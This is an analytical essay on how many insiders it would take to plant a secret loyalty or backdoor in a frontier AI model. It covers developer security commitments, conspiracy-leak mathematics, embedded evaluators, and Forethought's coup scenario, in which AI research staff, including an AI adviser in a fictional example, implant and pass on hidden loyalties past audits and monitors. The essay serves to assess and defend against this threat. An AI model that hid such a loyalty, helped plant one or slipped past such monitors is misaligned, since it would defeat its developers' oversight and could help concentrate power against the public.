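A company can measure how often its reviewers miss faults and whether they miss the same ones. Banerjee and Aarne propose planting known bad samples to see whether the data filters catch them, and the same test would work on people. Suppose a company plants 40 harmless faults and each of its three reviewers misses 20. If their mistakes are independent, all three should miss the same fault about 5 times. If they all miss the same 16, they share a blind spot, and the company would gain more from a reviewer with different training or tools than from a fourth of the same kind. The test would still overstate how well the reviewers perform, because staff can only plant faults they think of, and a plotter who knows the reviewers may choose faults they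 are more likely to miss.

### Davidson's three levels

Davidson's January 2026 note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, describes three security levels, Plans C, B and A. A company at Plan C relies on audits of its trained models. Plan B adds reliable protection against anyone swapping a widely used model for one with different weights or a different prompt. Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all training data, which the company can use to filter out poisoned data before training or to guide its audits afterwards.

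Davidson suspected, in a self-described rough research note, that frontier companies were at Plan C. This was not based on a survey or an inspection, but it was a reasonable guess, because preventing swaps everywhere a company runs its models is a large engineering job and few customers would ask for it.

The levels describe protections without giving a number of conspirators, but the counting method can be applied to them. At Plan C, one person may be enough to swap the model. At Plan B, the plotter has to deal with more colleagues, and at Plan A, the plot must also get past people who inspect the actual training examples.

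Davidson expects Plan B to be inadequate eventually. Davidson thinks companies will probably have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI systems could do much of the engineering, but Plan B is more likely if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Davidson would therefore put about 55% of extra research effort into methods that work under Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C, where machine-learning research can do little because the problem is ordinary security.

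Davidson sees weaknesses even at Plan A. A company might have to treat data generated partway through a training run with extra caution, or limit who knows how its filters work. Both measures would raise the number of insiders needed by separating duties further, since the people able to add data would no longer know what the filters look for.

Anthropic has since moved some way up this scale. In October 2026 it reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals, that it had built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. The prototype runs on the systems that serve users. While developing it, the company began signing all model outputs in its internal traffic, and this has already caught one rare, harmless fault. In *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and retired targets, Anthropic says it took on the project because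 sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training to serve their own ends.

That is the right kind of protection against a swap, but a prototype that detects mismatches doesn't yet reliably prevent swaps. The protection also depends on who can register the correct weights. If one engineer can register a new set alone, that engineer can still swap the weights, and every check will pass.

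Anthropic also aims, by 1 January 2027, to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. One danger the company lists is that insiders might manipulate the training of its models. These measures would move Anthropic towards Plan A, provided the records cover every training example and the people who keep them can't change them.

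Anthropic has, however, cut back one independent check that a plotter would have to evade. It used to review a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution. In October 2026 it reported that it no longer did so routinely, because the check had found nothing that its other reviews were not already catching, and that a recent run on another sample had also flagged nothing. The decision reasonably saves resources, but these results are weak evidence that nobody had tampered with the data, because the check was meant to find glaring conflicts and a sample will often miss a few hundred examples in a large dataset.

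Anthropic was probably somewhere between Plan C and Plan B at the end of 2026. An assessor would be wise to assume that any other developer is at Plan C until it can demonstrate that an engineer who tries to swap a model will fail.

### Which insiders the promises cover

Discussions of AI security often refer to five levels that RAND, an American research institute, set out in 2024. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Protection against insiders begins at level 3. But RAND's scale covers the theft of model weights, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that no equivalent scale exists for integrity, meaning protection against secret changes. A company could make its model almost impossible to steal and still let one employee overwrite it.

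What Anthropic's published promises cover depends heavily on how the company defines an insider. In May 2025, it changed the scope of ASL-3, a security standard aimed mainly at theft. Until then, the only insiders explicitly excluded from that scope were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) calls the change a minor revision that excludes all "sophisticated insiders" and any insider compromised by a state.

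Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had continuing access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access, regardless of skill. That definition includes the infrastructure engineers who could swap a checkpoint and probably most of the researchers who could fine-tune one. The policy's security standard therefore did not commit Anthropic to protecting against the people best placed to implant a secret loyalty. It covered the rest of the staff, who would have needed those people's help to implant one.

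A company may still have controls on the people its promise excludes. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans, many of them already in operation, to end permanent high-level access to weights. Staff would have to give a reason for each request, confirm it with a hardware device and get another employee's approval. They would then get temporary access with as few permissions as possible. The plans also included mandatory review of production code, central logs and fake model weights as bait for intruders. If these controls work as described, a lone engineer can no longer act unseen. But a plot needs another conspirator only if the colleague who approves the access can tell a malicious request from an ordinary one, and the two may look identical in a team whose job is to work on the weights.

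In 2026 Anthropic replaced its older policy with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The most demanding recommendation about insiders is among those for the industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. The argument should account for the possibility that someone modifies a model without permission. Anthropic expects this to require controls on staff "up to and including the company's CEO".

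The recommendation applies once AI systems can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or have dramatically accelerated AI progress. In its roadmap, Anthropic considered something like this plausible as soon as early 2027. But the company does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not, because it fears that careful developers would fall behind and careless ones would set the pace of AI development. Its own plan for that stage centres on the development records due in January, ambitious security projects and systematic audits. These should reveal more about what insiders do, but the plan does not promise to stop them.

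In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic promises a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one. That is a fair criticism of most of the policy. However, Anthropic does require a public review by at least one outside party when a risk report both covers models past the automation threshold and leaves out important information. An outside reader of a report still can't tell whether someone has altered a file.

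In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". That rating covers sabotage by an AI model acting on its own, for instance by poisoning the training data of its successors. The other three ratings cover automated research and two kinds of chemical or biological weapons production. None of the four measures the risk that an employee trains a model to serve somebody, so they shouldn't be cited as evidence about secret loyalties.

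A control also has to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had not been protecting the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but it admitted that its February report had not considered those platforms and that it now thought other unknown problems of the same kind were more likely.

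Although the filters had nothing to do with loyalties, the case matters for the headcount because a well-funded safety team wrongly believed a control was in force on platforms that contractors use. Testing can also be incomplete. When Anthropic published its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, it had to clarify that its simulated attacks on the system that monitors reinforcement learning had covered only one key component. An assessor who adds one conspirator for each control on a company's list should leave out the controls that nobody has tried to defeat.

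Anyone assessing OpenAI or Google DeepMind should ask the same three questions: whether the company's security claim covers changes to a model as well as theft, whether it covers staff who already have access to weights and training data, and whether it covers the chief executive. A company that answers only the first question leaves out those staff and the chief executive, who have the easiest route to implanting a secret loyalty.

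### Executives who can waive the rules

Required approvals raise the number only if nobody can cancel them. Suppose a change needs approval from five careful reviewers, all of whom would spot a planted loyalty. The reviewers and the engineer who makes the change must then all take part knowingly, so the number is six. If the chief executive can declare an emergency and suspend review, the number falls to one, the chief executive, or to two if the engineer has to know the purpose of the change. An engineer who is told that the change is an urgent and confidential security fix may never ask what it does.

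An executive can usually get around a rule without openly abolishing it, by reassigning a stubborn reviewer, restricting who may see a project or setting a deadline that leaves no time for review. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as examples of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability. All three companies had formal controls. Executives at an AI company may be more tempted to evade such controls than those at a car maker, because a loyal model could be worth far more to them than a few years of better sales.

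Some waivers are official policy. Under one of its archived goals, Anthropic let its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, allow temporary use of a new model inside the company before its alignment audit was complete. The company expected the officer usually to agree, as long as the audit followed within a reasonable time and a second approval was sought. It retired the goal in October 2026 while it reconsidered its alignment targets. Such a rule has good reasons behind it, since people learn about a model by using it, but it would have let a secretly loyal model work inside the company for a time, perhaps on its code and training data, with one person's permission.

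Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on each risk report and on any development or release plans that follow from it. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its competitors are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report. The board must approve any changes to the policy. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least 200 employees receive the full text of each risk report.

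These rules make it harder for a chief executive to push through a release that others think is unsafe. They do much less to stop a secret change to a model that everyone thinks is safe, because the people who sign would not know about the change. The second signature is also a weaker check if the chief executive can dismiss the person who gives it.

Forethought argues that security against secret loyalties should hold up against senior executives, but concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It says some safeguards are beyond any one leader's reach, such as government oversight and terms of service that software enforces, and others become harder to remove once they work smoothly and people accept the reasons for them. It also hopes that leaders who never see a clear opportunity won't start planning. That last point depends heavily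 on the leader, but the first seems right, since a safeguard binds an executive only if removing it takes the agreement of someone the executive can't overrule.

Cryptography can help enforce a rule that several people must approve a change. For example, a developer could split its signing key among five people and require any three of them to approve a new checkpoint. A chief executive with one share would then have to recruit or deceive two other holders, whose job is to check. If every approval required a share held by someone outside the company, the plotters would have to recruit or deceive that person too. The software that checks the signatures needs the same protection, since otherwise an executive could bypass the key by ordering an engineer to replace the software. An assessor should therefore treat changing a rule as another way to implant a loyalty, and count the approvals it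 requires.

Outsiders with permanent access to the company could also raise the number. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside testers usually get, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this and protect the evaluators' independence. An evaluator who sees only what the company chooses to show doesn't raise the number, but the plotters must deceive or recruit one who can read the logs and whose employer the chief executive doesn't pay.

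Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of these measures significantly reduce productivity, which keeps companies from adopting them. Suppose a developer makes 500 changes a day to its training data and code, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Requiring one more reviewer per change would then add about 167 hours of work a day, the full-time work of about 21 people. If the developer doesn't hire them, its existing staff will have to review faster and will gradually start approving changes out of habit.

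Anthropic has been trying to measure how much extreme security precautions would slow its normal work, and by October 2026 it had built prototype environments to test this. It had postponed the project's first phase by four and a half months so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. After early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, which is when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It has since said that it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. The two projects it chose to begin with did not include other ideas on its original list, such as continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs and a system in which even researchers never access the raw weights.

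A developer can limit the burden by reserving the strictest approvals for the few changes that matter most, such as the final mix of post-training data and the checkpoint that goes into service. Researchers could then experiment freely on copies that never reach users or do important work inside the company. Emergencies need a separate rule, because a company whose model is doing harm can't wait for three key-holders to respond. The company could let any engineer on duty shut the model down or return to a checkpoint that has already passed every approval, and still require the full set of signatures for anything new. An executive could not then use a claimed emergency to deploy an unapproved model.

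## How many people could keep the secret

Every extra conspirator might confess, boast or make a careless mistake, which limits how many people can join a plot before it is likely to be exposed. A plot is feasible only if it needs no more people than that limit.

### Grimes's formula

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) tries to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. It tests popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, by estimating how soon somebody would have talked.

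The model assumes that a single leak exposes the plot and that each of the *N* conspirators has the same chance *p* of leaking in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats the remainder, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, as the average number of leaks per year, so the chance of exposure within *t* years is

1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

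Suppose each conspirator has a 1% chance of leaking per year. Over five years, a plot of five people then has about a 22% chance of exposure, and a plot of fifty about 92%. But Grimes's preferred estimate of the annual leak rate is about four in a million per person. At that rate, the chance of exposure over five years is about 1 in 10,000 for five people and 1 in 1,000 for fifty.

The same formula gives the largest group that stays below a chosen risk of exposure over five years. The first two rows of the table use the lowest and highest leak rates that Grimes estimated, and the other two use assumed rates.

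| Chance that one person leaks in a year | Largest group at 5% risk | At 20% risk | At 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million | about 2,500 | about 11,000 | about 36,000 |
| 245 in a million | 42 | about 190 | about 600 |
| 1% | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 5% | none | none | 2 |

At a 1% leak rate, an employee who fears prison and accepts only a 5% risk must work alone. A foreign service that accepts a 50% risk can involve fourteen people. If the secret has to last only one year, the cautious employee can be part of a group of five.

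### Where the leak rate comes from

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals. The first was PRISM, a mass surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. The second was the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin could have cured them. The third was misleading forensic evidence from the FBI laboratory, which came out six years after Frederic Whitehurst, who worked there, began to complain. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved the formula for *p*. The results were 4.09 in a million for the NSA, 4.20 in a million for Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI.

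These figures are deliberately low because Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees, all 6,700 officers of the Public Health Service and all 500 FBI forensic staff as conspirators. He acknowledged that far fewer probably knew. If only the FBI's 28 hair analysts knew, the same calculation gives a leak rate of 0.44% a year, about eighteen times his figure for the FBI and a thousand times his figure for the NSA.

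Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, criticises these headcounts but also describes a bias in the opposite direction. All three secrets came out, and undiscovered secrets can't be included, so the sample may overstate how likely conspirators are to leak. Grimes conceded this possibility but thought the inflated headcounts more than offset it.

A more basic objection, which Hagen takes from the philosopher M Dentith, is that none of the three people who exposed the scandals was a conspirator. Whitehurst reported fraud he had taken no part in. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee experiment, was a worried official whose managers had not taken him seriously, and Snowden discovered a programme that others had designed. Hagen partly defends Grimes, since all three worked inside or for the institutions involved. But on that reading, *p* measures how often someone near a secret notices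 and reports it, not how often a conspirator talks.

The paper also contained a mathematical error. Three days after publication, a reader called nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that its equations for shrinking groups let the chance of exposure fall over time, even though a secret can't become unexposed. Grimes (2016) fixed those equations in *Correction*. The error does not affect the formula above, which is for a group of constant size. Another reader in the same discussion objected that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three cases when one value was over fifty times the others. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were an improvement on none. That's true, but with a range this wide, an assessor can't tell whether a plot could stay secret with forty people or with thousands.

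The formula also doesn't account for differences between people or changes over time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that a plot of constant size is as likely to leak in its tenth year as in its first. But real conspirators fall out, change jobs and develop regrets. The formula assumes the group is already complete, so it leaves out the risk of recruiting members. If each colleague approached has an 80% chance of agreeing and keeping quiet, a plotter who needs four of them has only a 41% chance of recruiting them all.

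Better data may not exist. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on insider risk from people and AI, observe that many established personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them. They also judge that the most harmful insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a hostile intelligence service. Such insiders may well leak less often than ordinary employees who feel guilty.

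The model is still good evidence against very large plots, but it can't rule out small ones. Even at Grimes's lowest leak rate, a secret that thousands of people share is likely to come out within decades. But Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calculates that at the same rate, 100 conspirators would have only about a 4% chance of being exposed within a century. Ross adds that a small plot doesn't have to grow to survive an investigation, because its members can mislead the investigators without recruiting them.

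For small groups, the formula is close to *N* × *p* × *t*, so doubling the number of conspirators roughly doubles the risk of a leak, whatever the value of *p*. Controls that force a plotter to recruit a second or third person are therefore useful even though *p* is unknown. It is much less certain how they would affect a plotter's decision, because a very small risk would still be very small if it doubled.

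### Colleagues who notice

Grimes's calculation leaves out discovery by people outside the plot, which may be the larger danger when the plot is small. Suppose outsiders would find a secret loyalty on average once in ten years, and each conspirator has a 1% chance of leaking each year. A lone plotter then has a 42% chance of exposure within five years, nearly all of it from outsiders. If a second conspirator could halve the outsiders' rate, for example by steering an audit away from the evidence, the total risk would fall to about 30%, even though the risk of a leak would double. A developer can make such a recruit less useful to the plotter by giving several independent groups a chance to find the loyalty, so that no single conspirator can mislead them all.

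Colleagues who notice something also have to get somebody to act. Whitehurst's superiors ignored several hundred letters he wrote to them between 1992 and 1997. An engineer at an AI company who found a strange batch of training data would have the same problem if they reported it to the manager who had ordered it.

Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, which helps if the report reaches someone outside the accused's control. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so a data engineer who noticed something odd might not qualify. The engineer might also stay silent because they doubt that a few suspicious examples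 amount to a catastrophic danger.

Even a clear accusation may not be believed. Hagen points out that several people have seemed to confess to a part in famous assassinations without persuading the authorities or the press. An accusation about a model should be easier to check, because investigators can examine the model's training data, checkpoints and access logs. This is another reason to keep those records where the accused can't alter them.

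Hagen also notes that a conspiracy can achieve its purpose before anyone exposes it. A whistleblower who comes forward in the fifth year is too late if a loyal model helped its principal seize power in the second. But if the model would act only on a rare opportunity, exposure before that opportunity arises could let the developer withdraw the model.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator gives worried staff someone to talk to who doesn't depend on their managers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent,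 so they cannot hold shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions.

Anthropic has already used that right extensively. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

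The British parliament has not been able to see the evidence either. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons business committee, shows that Anthropic had declined to give the committee the full report. On 4 December, Byrne asked again, this time for a confidential copy.

The size of METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research gives an idea of how much evaluators can cover, though the study didn't test whether they could find a plot. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with some fifteen interviews. A team that small could examine a few suspicious changes closely but could not check every change to a model.

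OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Both projects are designed to find misbehaviour by models rather than tampering by employees, although an evaluator who examines training might notice signs of tampering.

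Access to staff is a bigger weakness. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an engineer who suspects an executive is unlikely to come forward if the company will hear about it first.

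Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. The programme is still an improvement on the arrangement in June, when METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before publishing its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Access during development matters because tests of a finished model can miss important evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model itself. The most useful evidence of a secret loyalty may be a data record or an employee's account, which an outsider who can only question the finished model would not see. An assessor should assume that embedded evaluators add only slightly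 to the plotters' risk of exposure until their assignment includes looking for tampering by staff and anyone at the company can speak to them in confidence.

### A short list of principals

Banerjee thinks defenders have an advantage because every secret loyalty has a principal and there are few plausible principals. Banerjee puts the number at about 25 high-priority names, or at most 2,000 if all the technical insiders are included. The shorter list includes officials in the United States and allied countries as well as in hostile states. A developer could test a model for loyalty to each of these principals in realistic situations where a loyal model would have reason to act.

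The number of audits is manageable. If 25 names take 20,000 automated audits, as in the earlier example, 2,000 names would take 1.6 million. These could run without human testers, but someone would have to examine the results.

The harder problem is that auditors may miss a secret loyalty even when they know the right name. When Lamerton and Roger told their auditors which politician a model favoured, detection stayed low. False alarms also increase with the length of the list of names. If a test wrongly flags 1% of innocent names, a list of 25 will usually produce no false alarms, but a list of 2,000 will produce about 20, and investigators would have to look into all of them to find one real principal.

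The list may also be incomplete. It leaves out private investors, criminal groups and rival companies, and tests that name an organisation's leader might miss a loyalty to the organisation itself. Banerjee's shorter list is therefore a good place to start testing, but a clean result for 25 names is weak evidence that a model has no principal. A company's own chief executive is on the list, so someone who doesn't report to the chief executive should run that test.

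Banerjee also suggests having models from different companies check each other's work, since one plotter is unlikely to have compromised them all. This could expose a loyalty that affects ordinary answers. It would be less likely to expose one that seldom activates, because the models would have to be working on the same task when it activates. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, and expects the check to lose its value if that happens.

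### Removing a plotter who is caught

Banerjee thinks defenders have another advantage because they need to catch each attacker only once. A researcher caught planting a loyalty would lose their job, face prosecution or be unable to work at any frontier company. The developer could then retrain the model with more confidence. Accidental misalignment has no culprit to remove, so the same fault might return in the next training run.

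A larger plot gives investigators more people to catch, and the first one caught may name the rest in return for a lighter sentence. That risk should make a cautious plotter recruit fewer people.

It works less well against a state, as Banerjee acknowledges, because a foreign service can stay hidden in a network and is hard to prosecute. A state can also send another recruit if the first fails. If a developer stops 80% of attempts, a lone employee with one try has a 20% chance of succeeding. A state that can replace its recruit four times gets five tries and has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer learns enough from each failure to stop the next. xAI's experience suggests that companies don't always learn enough. It found and reversed an unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in February 2025, but someone made another in May.

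Removing a plotter also requires knowing who it was. Investigators who find that a model favours a certain politician still don't know who trained it to, or whether the politician knew. The logs may show the account of an employee whose login an intruder had stolen, and if the company fires that employee, the real plotter can try again.

A chief executive who plants a loyalty is the hardest insider to remove, because the people who discover it may work for that executive. The board or a court could act, but only if the evidence reached them. Banerjee aims to deter plotters by making detection likely and punishment severe, but this will not deter an executive who expects to control the investigation and the punishment.

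## How automated AI research could remove the human helpers

A chief executive may be able to waive a developer's rules, but has so far needed other people to do the technical work. An engineer told to alter a model might refuse, or work out the purpose and tell somebody. If AI systems did that work, the executive would not need human help.

Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how one leader could use AI systems to plant a secret loyalty without anyone else knowing. The loyalty could then pass from one generation of models to the next.

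### The argument in four steps

First, a developer replaces its research staff with AI systems. This requires AI that can do the whole job, including deciding what to try next and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. Forethought assumes systems that are better than the best human experts. Competition alone gives a company reason to automate its research, so nobody has to be plotting at this stage.

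Second, the argument assumes that the AI staff put the leader's orders above everything else they have learned to respect, except perhaps the law. Forethought calls such systems "singularly loyal", and their loyalty can be open. In one of its scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out unethical orders that are legal, and Forethought thinks these could include an order to plant a loyalty in the next model.

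Third, the leader orders the AI staff to make the next generation secretly loyal. More has to go right at this step than at the others. The AI systems must be able to build a loyalty that does what the leader wants, the new model must pass the developer's tests, and the order and the work must stay hidden from anyone who would object. Forethought accepts that detection will improve too, but worries that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or may not get to see the training data.

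Fourth, the loyal AI systems pass the loyalty on to their successors, including those that governments and armies eventually buy. The loyalty has to survive every transfer. If each one worked 90% of the time, five in a row would work only 59% of the time; at 99% each, they would work 95% of the time. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, which has to survive whatever training comes next, a loyal system could improve these odds by testing its successor and trying again.

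In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, which discusses the study, Davidson says a general-purpose model probably won't control an army's robots and drones directly. Hundreds of specialised systems would do that, and military contractors might have people or other AI systems review their designs. Passing a loyalty from one of a company's models to the next is therefore easier than getting it into weapons, which may prove too difficult.

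The study gives a fictional example of how this could begin without a plot. In 2030, Nathan Reeves runs a US government AI project and gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later he fears that Pentagon officials will weaponise his technology, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. By then he no longer works with the dozens of human teams who might have objected. The number of people needed to implant a secret loyalty can fall to one before anyone wants to take advantage of that, so an assessor should count them without waiting for signs of a motive.

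### Skill, labour and witnesses

Automation makes a small plot easier in three separate ways, which need not arrive together.

A plotter who didn't know how to plant a loyalty would otherwise need to recruit a specialist, but a sufficiently capable AI can supply the skill. A release manager or an executive who had never trained a model might then be able to act alone, even if AI hadn't replaced any of the company's staff. This also changes who the likely plotters are, because access starts to matter more than expertise. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI is this capable and then direct a company's own automated researcher to do the work.

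AI can also do the labour. An expert's time is limited, and every colleague who shares the work must either know its purpose or believe a false one. Davidson, who admits to not knowing how the companies are organised internally, told AXRP that the staff who shape a model's final character are probably best placed to plant a loyalty, ideally by colluding with the team that tests for misalignment. If people do those jobs, this requires at least two conspirators, unless the first team can see the second team's tests. If AI agents do them, both teams may be copies of one model following the same person's orders, so a company could keep the two teams formally separate without either being an independent check on the other.

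A model that knowingly plants a loyalty does a conspirator's job. It doesn't add to the headcount, which is a number of people.

Finally, automation leaves fewer people who might notice the plot. Having fewer observers does not change how many conspirators are needed, but it lowers the risk of discovery, so a plotter may attempt something that once seemed too dangerous. Suppose 40 people see some part of a training run, and each has a 2% chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 55%. If only four people see it, the chance is 8%.

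The remaining staff also have more to review. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Junior technical positions, whose holders often see data and code directly, also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring.

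Automating research might give a company more witnesses than it had before, if the AI agents would report a planted loyalty to someone independent of the leader. These agents can read every change to a dataset, which no human team does.

### How much of the work AI does now

The best public collection of figures is Apollo Research's *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). It divides AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions, and gathers what the companies have disclosed about each. The table gives the main figures.

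| Kind of work | What the companies have disclosed | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the research | Claude writes over 90% of the code merged at Anthropic, and leads 26% of its research and development work, against under 1% in February 2026. OpenAI's research staff use 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday. | Make the request, supervise, correct and approve |
| Reviewing it | Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. | Read about 50 of them |
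| Making decisions | No comparable figures | Set the overall direction, and approve releases and other major steps |

The 90% figure is less informative than it looks, because an engineer can decide exactly what a program should do and leave the typing to Claude. The 26% figure is more useful because it covers work that AI "leads", meaning that AI completes most of it from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve the results. This figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also found that Claude was not working fully autonomously in any part of the research measured. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators verify such measurements.

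So the first step of the succession argument had not happened at Anthropic by August 2026. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that averages can mislead. People might stay involved in most research while AI leads every task in one line of it. A plotter needs only one such line, if its results go into a model that is deployed.

People now read only 50 of the 100,000 transcripts that the monitors flag each week, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag only one or two in every thousand, the platform must produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people read roughly one in every one to two million. Automated filters and AI-written summaries pick out the cases that seem to matter most, so whether a person ever sees evidence of a plot depends almost entirely on that software. Anthropic had not extensively tested the summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards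 for its human reviewers as future work.

These monitors are also meant mainly to detect AI systems that misbehave, and a system that plants a loyalty on its leader's orders might appear to be doing its job.

Ordinary code review is also being automated. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed code change. The company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which human engineers had missed. It may be much less useful against a planted loyalty than against honest mistakes, because Claude also writes most of the code, and a compromised model can't independently check its own work.

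People have kept decision-making longer than any other part of AI research. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues treat the growth in AI-led work as a sign that safety assessments and release decisions are passing to AI, but the body of their report describes decision-making as the least automated part, which fits the evidence better. The remaining decision-makers are a concern because they include chief executives, chief scientists and the officers in charge of safety policies. Banerjee worries most about company leaders, partly because automation will reach their jobs last.

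Human approval may also be a weaker check than it used to be. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They don't give the share who would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the effect is unclear. Still, an honest executive who approves a release on an AI agent's advice could easily be an unwitting helper.

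Companies have a strong reason to keep removing people from the research process. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so each approval the company drops speeds up its research. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect to automate the whole process in 2027 or 2028, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that designs its own successor without human help as possible but not inevitable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

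### Would the models refuse?

An AI system, like a human engineer, might refuse to plant a secret loyalty. Forethought wants developers to require this refusal in their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Under its proposal, models that do AI research would refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around security, and several independent groups would then try to make them break the rule.

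The scenario with the AI engineers shows that such a rule has to be more specific than an instruction to obey the law. It also has to specify who can act for the company. Claude's constitution puts Anthropic first, but that doesn't by itself establish whether a chief executive acting alone counts as Anthropic. An assessor should check that a developer's specification forbids secret loyalties by name, binds the company's own leaders to that prohibition, and applies it to models used only inside the company.

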